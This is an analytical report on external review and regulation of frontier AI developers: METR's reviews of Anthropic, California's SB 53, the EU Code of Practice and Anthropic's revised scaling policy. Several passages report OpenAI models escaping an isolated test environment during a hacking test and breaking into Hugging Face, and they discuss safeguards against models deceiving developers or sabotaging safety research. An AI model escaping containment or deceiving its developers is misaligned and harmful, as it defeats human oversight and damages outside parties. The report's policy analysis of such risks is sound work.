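Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that embedded evaluators verify whether companies keep their safety commitments, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. A month before the new terms, SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a building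 that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

The October terms partly address this, because a reviewer is much more useful when the company cannot silence it. But METR is still not in the position of a bank supervisor, because Anthropic chose it and no outside authority requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but an organisation that needs access to unreleased models for its work has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it takes no money. Homewood and colleagues worried that auditors would be lenient with clients to keep their fees, and the need for access could have the same effect.

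METR's record gives some reason to trust it. It has told readers that a client's report failed to support its conclusion, and that a client may have crossed its own warning line. But in every review whose verdict appears above, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low. The models may have been low-risk, as METR's reasons suggest. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous and the company disagrees.

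Redactions limit how far outsiders can judge a review for themselves. For the November review, which began before the new arrangement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research. That is a real danger, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement where the evidence matters most. A second reviewer with the same access could test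 that judgement, especially if someone other than Anthropic chose the reviewer.

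## Can company policies stand in for government regulation?

Companies can withdraw the access they give outsiders to their systems and drop the voluntary policies they adopt. Laws in California and the EU now require some of these practices, but Kodama and Chen's January 2026 guide to these laws shows that companies still decide much for themselves.

### What California and the EU require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and sets stricter rules for large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety policy and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect the fine, according to the penalty clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Business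 and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

The Code of Practice, by contrast, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act and may get more requests for information. The Act's safety requirements apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver.

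Both texts cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but they differ on several other points.

| | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that only one text lists | Models committing crimes such as extortion or theft on their own | Harmful manipulation |
| Security of model weights | The company describes its practices and must follow them | The company must at least defend against insiders and non-state attackers |
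| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the reports | Usually California's Office of Emergency Services | European AI Office |

The biggest difference is in outside review. Signatories of the Code agree to have independent external evaluators test each new frontier model. These evaluators should get adequate access, documentation, computing power and time, and the Code recommends at least twenty business days before release. Access may include a version of the model with minimal guardrails if the risk assessment calls for it and security allows. METR had none of these guarantees when it ran its early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude.

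The Code makes an exception for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This is sensible for minor updates, since a second full evaluation would probably reveal little. But a model with an unexpected ability may look much like its predecessor until someone qualified tests it, so the exception's reliability depends on how thoroughly the two models are compared.

SB 53 requires much less. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols,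 starting in 2030, but the final law does not. According to a later California Legislature analysis, lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The guide only describes the rules, so it is not evidence of what Chen thinks of them. It points whistleblowers to lawyers and reporting channels, so he and Kodama evidently wanted staff to be able to use their legal protections, but they could want that whether they thought the law too weak, too strong or about right. His name on the Homewood paper suggests he saw value in outside checks that SB 53 does not require, though that paper concerns voluntary reviews. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, also lists a Michael Chen among its thirteen authors. He is probably the same person, since the subject matches Chen's current job, but a report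 with thirteen authors is weak evidence of what any one of them believes.

### The company still writes the promise

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty but leaves its content to the company. In its policy, a company must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of models it uses only internally. The law does not specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards are enough.

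Suppose one company promises to have outsiders test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, and another promises to do so "where appropriate". Both then release a model that no outsider has tested. They took the same risk, but the first can be fined for breaking its policy, while the second probably hasn't broken its own. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague policies, when METR wanted specific ones. The fines are also small for the companies that could face them. The maximum for one violation is at most 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large, although fines for several violations would add up.

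The first public dispute over SB 53 was about how to read a vaguely worded company policy. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's policy required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also act independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

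OpenAI may have been right about what its promise meant, but it was interpreting that promise when a stricter reading would have delayed a product. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models it used internally.

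That month's news exposed a different gap. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI did not have to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

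The statute is less clear than that, because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI might therefore have had a duty to report, depending on whether its models deceived the company or simply broke out. The Code of Practice has a simpler rule, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt.

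OpenAI itself asked for a stricter law a month later, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, it wanted California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to better secure the whole development process. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could not afford to comply, but might also be necessary. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to look closely at the rule's details, such as which developers it covers, but it does not make the rule bad.

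When California went to court over the attack, it used broader laws. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he also accused it of breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins, these remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. They also wouldn't depend on the wording of OpenAI's safety policy, since a business can create a public nuisance whatever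 it has promised.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's original policy contained the best-known version of the promise to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

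In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

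Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. This may well be the most likely situation, and it is when a voluntary pause would hurt Anthropic most. METR's 2023 design also allowed an exception in this situation, but only if the company announced that it was using it. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must discuss this in its risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve.

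Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, gives three reasons for it. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic's models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Governments had also acted slowly. Finally, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

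The first reason is a real difficulty, and METR had worried about it from the start. The third is a less convincing reason to drop the pledge, because the original promise to pause was meant for exactly the case in which a company cannot provide the necessary safeguards. Anthropic answers that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That depends on what other developers would do, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation had not yet arisen.

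Version 3.0 dropped a promise about what Anthropic would do, but it added disclosure and review requirements that critics of the policies had asked for. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders must review the report if it covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model counts as highly capable. Version 3.0 also kept the roughly annual third-party review of whether the company followed its main procedures.

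SB 53 allows this kind of exchange. A large developer must review its policy at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and even a weak justification meets the requirement. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material modification". This matters because Zhu found that companies often leave material changes out of their own accounts of a revision. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026, and a reader relying on the 30-day rule would depend on the company's judgment of which changes were material.

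The rule may not have applied to the February rewrite. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53, and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In the same post, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, but did so openly. It published the new policy on the day it took effect, with a long explanation, which is roughly what SB 53 would have required. A court might decide that the law covers the voluntary policy too, because the statute defines a frontier AI framework broadly enough to include it. Even then, the law would have required Anthropic to explain the change, not to keep the pledge.

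Having two documents also makes the policies harder to compare. METR's index of Anthropic's policies lists every version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but readers who want to know what California can enforce have to look at the compliance framework. A company could put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and limit the legal one to promises it can easily keep.

### Have the policies led to laws?

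METR hoped that the policies would serve as trials for later rules, and there is good evidence that they did. California's legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already established safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law made the practice compulsory for large developers. Anthropic and GovAI both credit company policies with influencing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic has a stake in this account, but the legislature's findings support it.

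Policies can also supplement the law. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as a statement of what best practice should be, even where that goes further than regulation. A company can revise its policy within weeks when a new danger appears, which few legislatures could do, but it can weaken the policy just as fast. Anthropic does not claim that policies are enough. In version 3.0 of its policy, it suggests that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

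Some critics think dangerous-capability tests and company policies took effort that could have gone into persuading politicians that the danger was real. They want governments to slow AI development directly, for instance by making developers liable for harm or stopping the construction of data centres. They argue that conditional commitments have not led to legislation, because nobody has worked out how a test result could trigger a legal duty, and the thresholds that lawmakers do use are based on computing power.

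Defenders reply that SB 53 and the Code of Practice contain much of what first appeared in company policies, while proposals to slow AI down have made almost no progress. SB 53 makes companies describe how they set thresholds, test against them and apply safeguards. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's recent history partly supports the defenders. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by Senator Scott Wiener. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, after lawmakers had softened it.

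The critics are right, though, that SB 53 does not require a developer to stop when a model reaches a dangerous level. A developer has that duty only if it has written one into its legally binding policy and has not since removed it. California has made companies publish their plans, but the halt central to METR's original idea remains voluntary. No one can know whether more direct regulation could have passed if its supporters had put the same effort into it.

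### The law at the end of 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026, so the standards for external evaluators now have legal force. In the United States, New York and Illinois now also have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. It also requires more detailed policies, which should leave less room for the vague promises that SB 53 allows.

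Illinois goes furthest on outside review, with an audit requirement that begins in 2028, two years before the date in California's abandoned draft. California will have a registry of AI auditors, which could help developers find an auditor but does not by itself require them to hire one.

On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Like the Seoul commitments, the accord is voluntary, and the government has no penalty for companies that don't do what they promised. No court can enforce it. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the federal government's preference for self-regulation with the bills that California was passing in the same weeks. Congress could also override state laws, but Anthropic argues that it should not do so without a rigorous federal system in their place.

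California may go further. On November 18, it published recommendations for new legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). If lawmakers adopted such standards, the state would for the first time decide part of what a company's policy has to achieve, and a compliance review would also check whether the company meets standards it did not write itself.

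Chen now advises the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents and must review them. Large developers also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The office therefore learns about unreleased models, but it cannot fine a company for breaking its own safety policy, since only the Attorney General can seek penalties. From January 1, 2027, the office must also report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires it to anonymise and combine the information, so these reports will not show which company had an incident.
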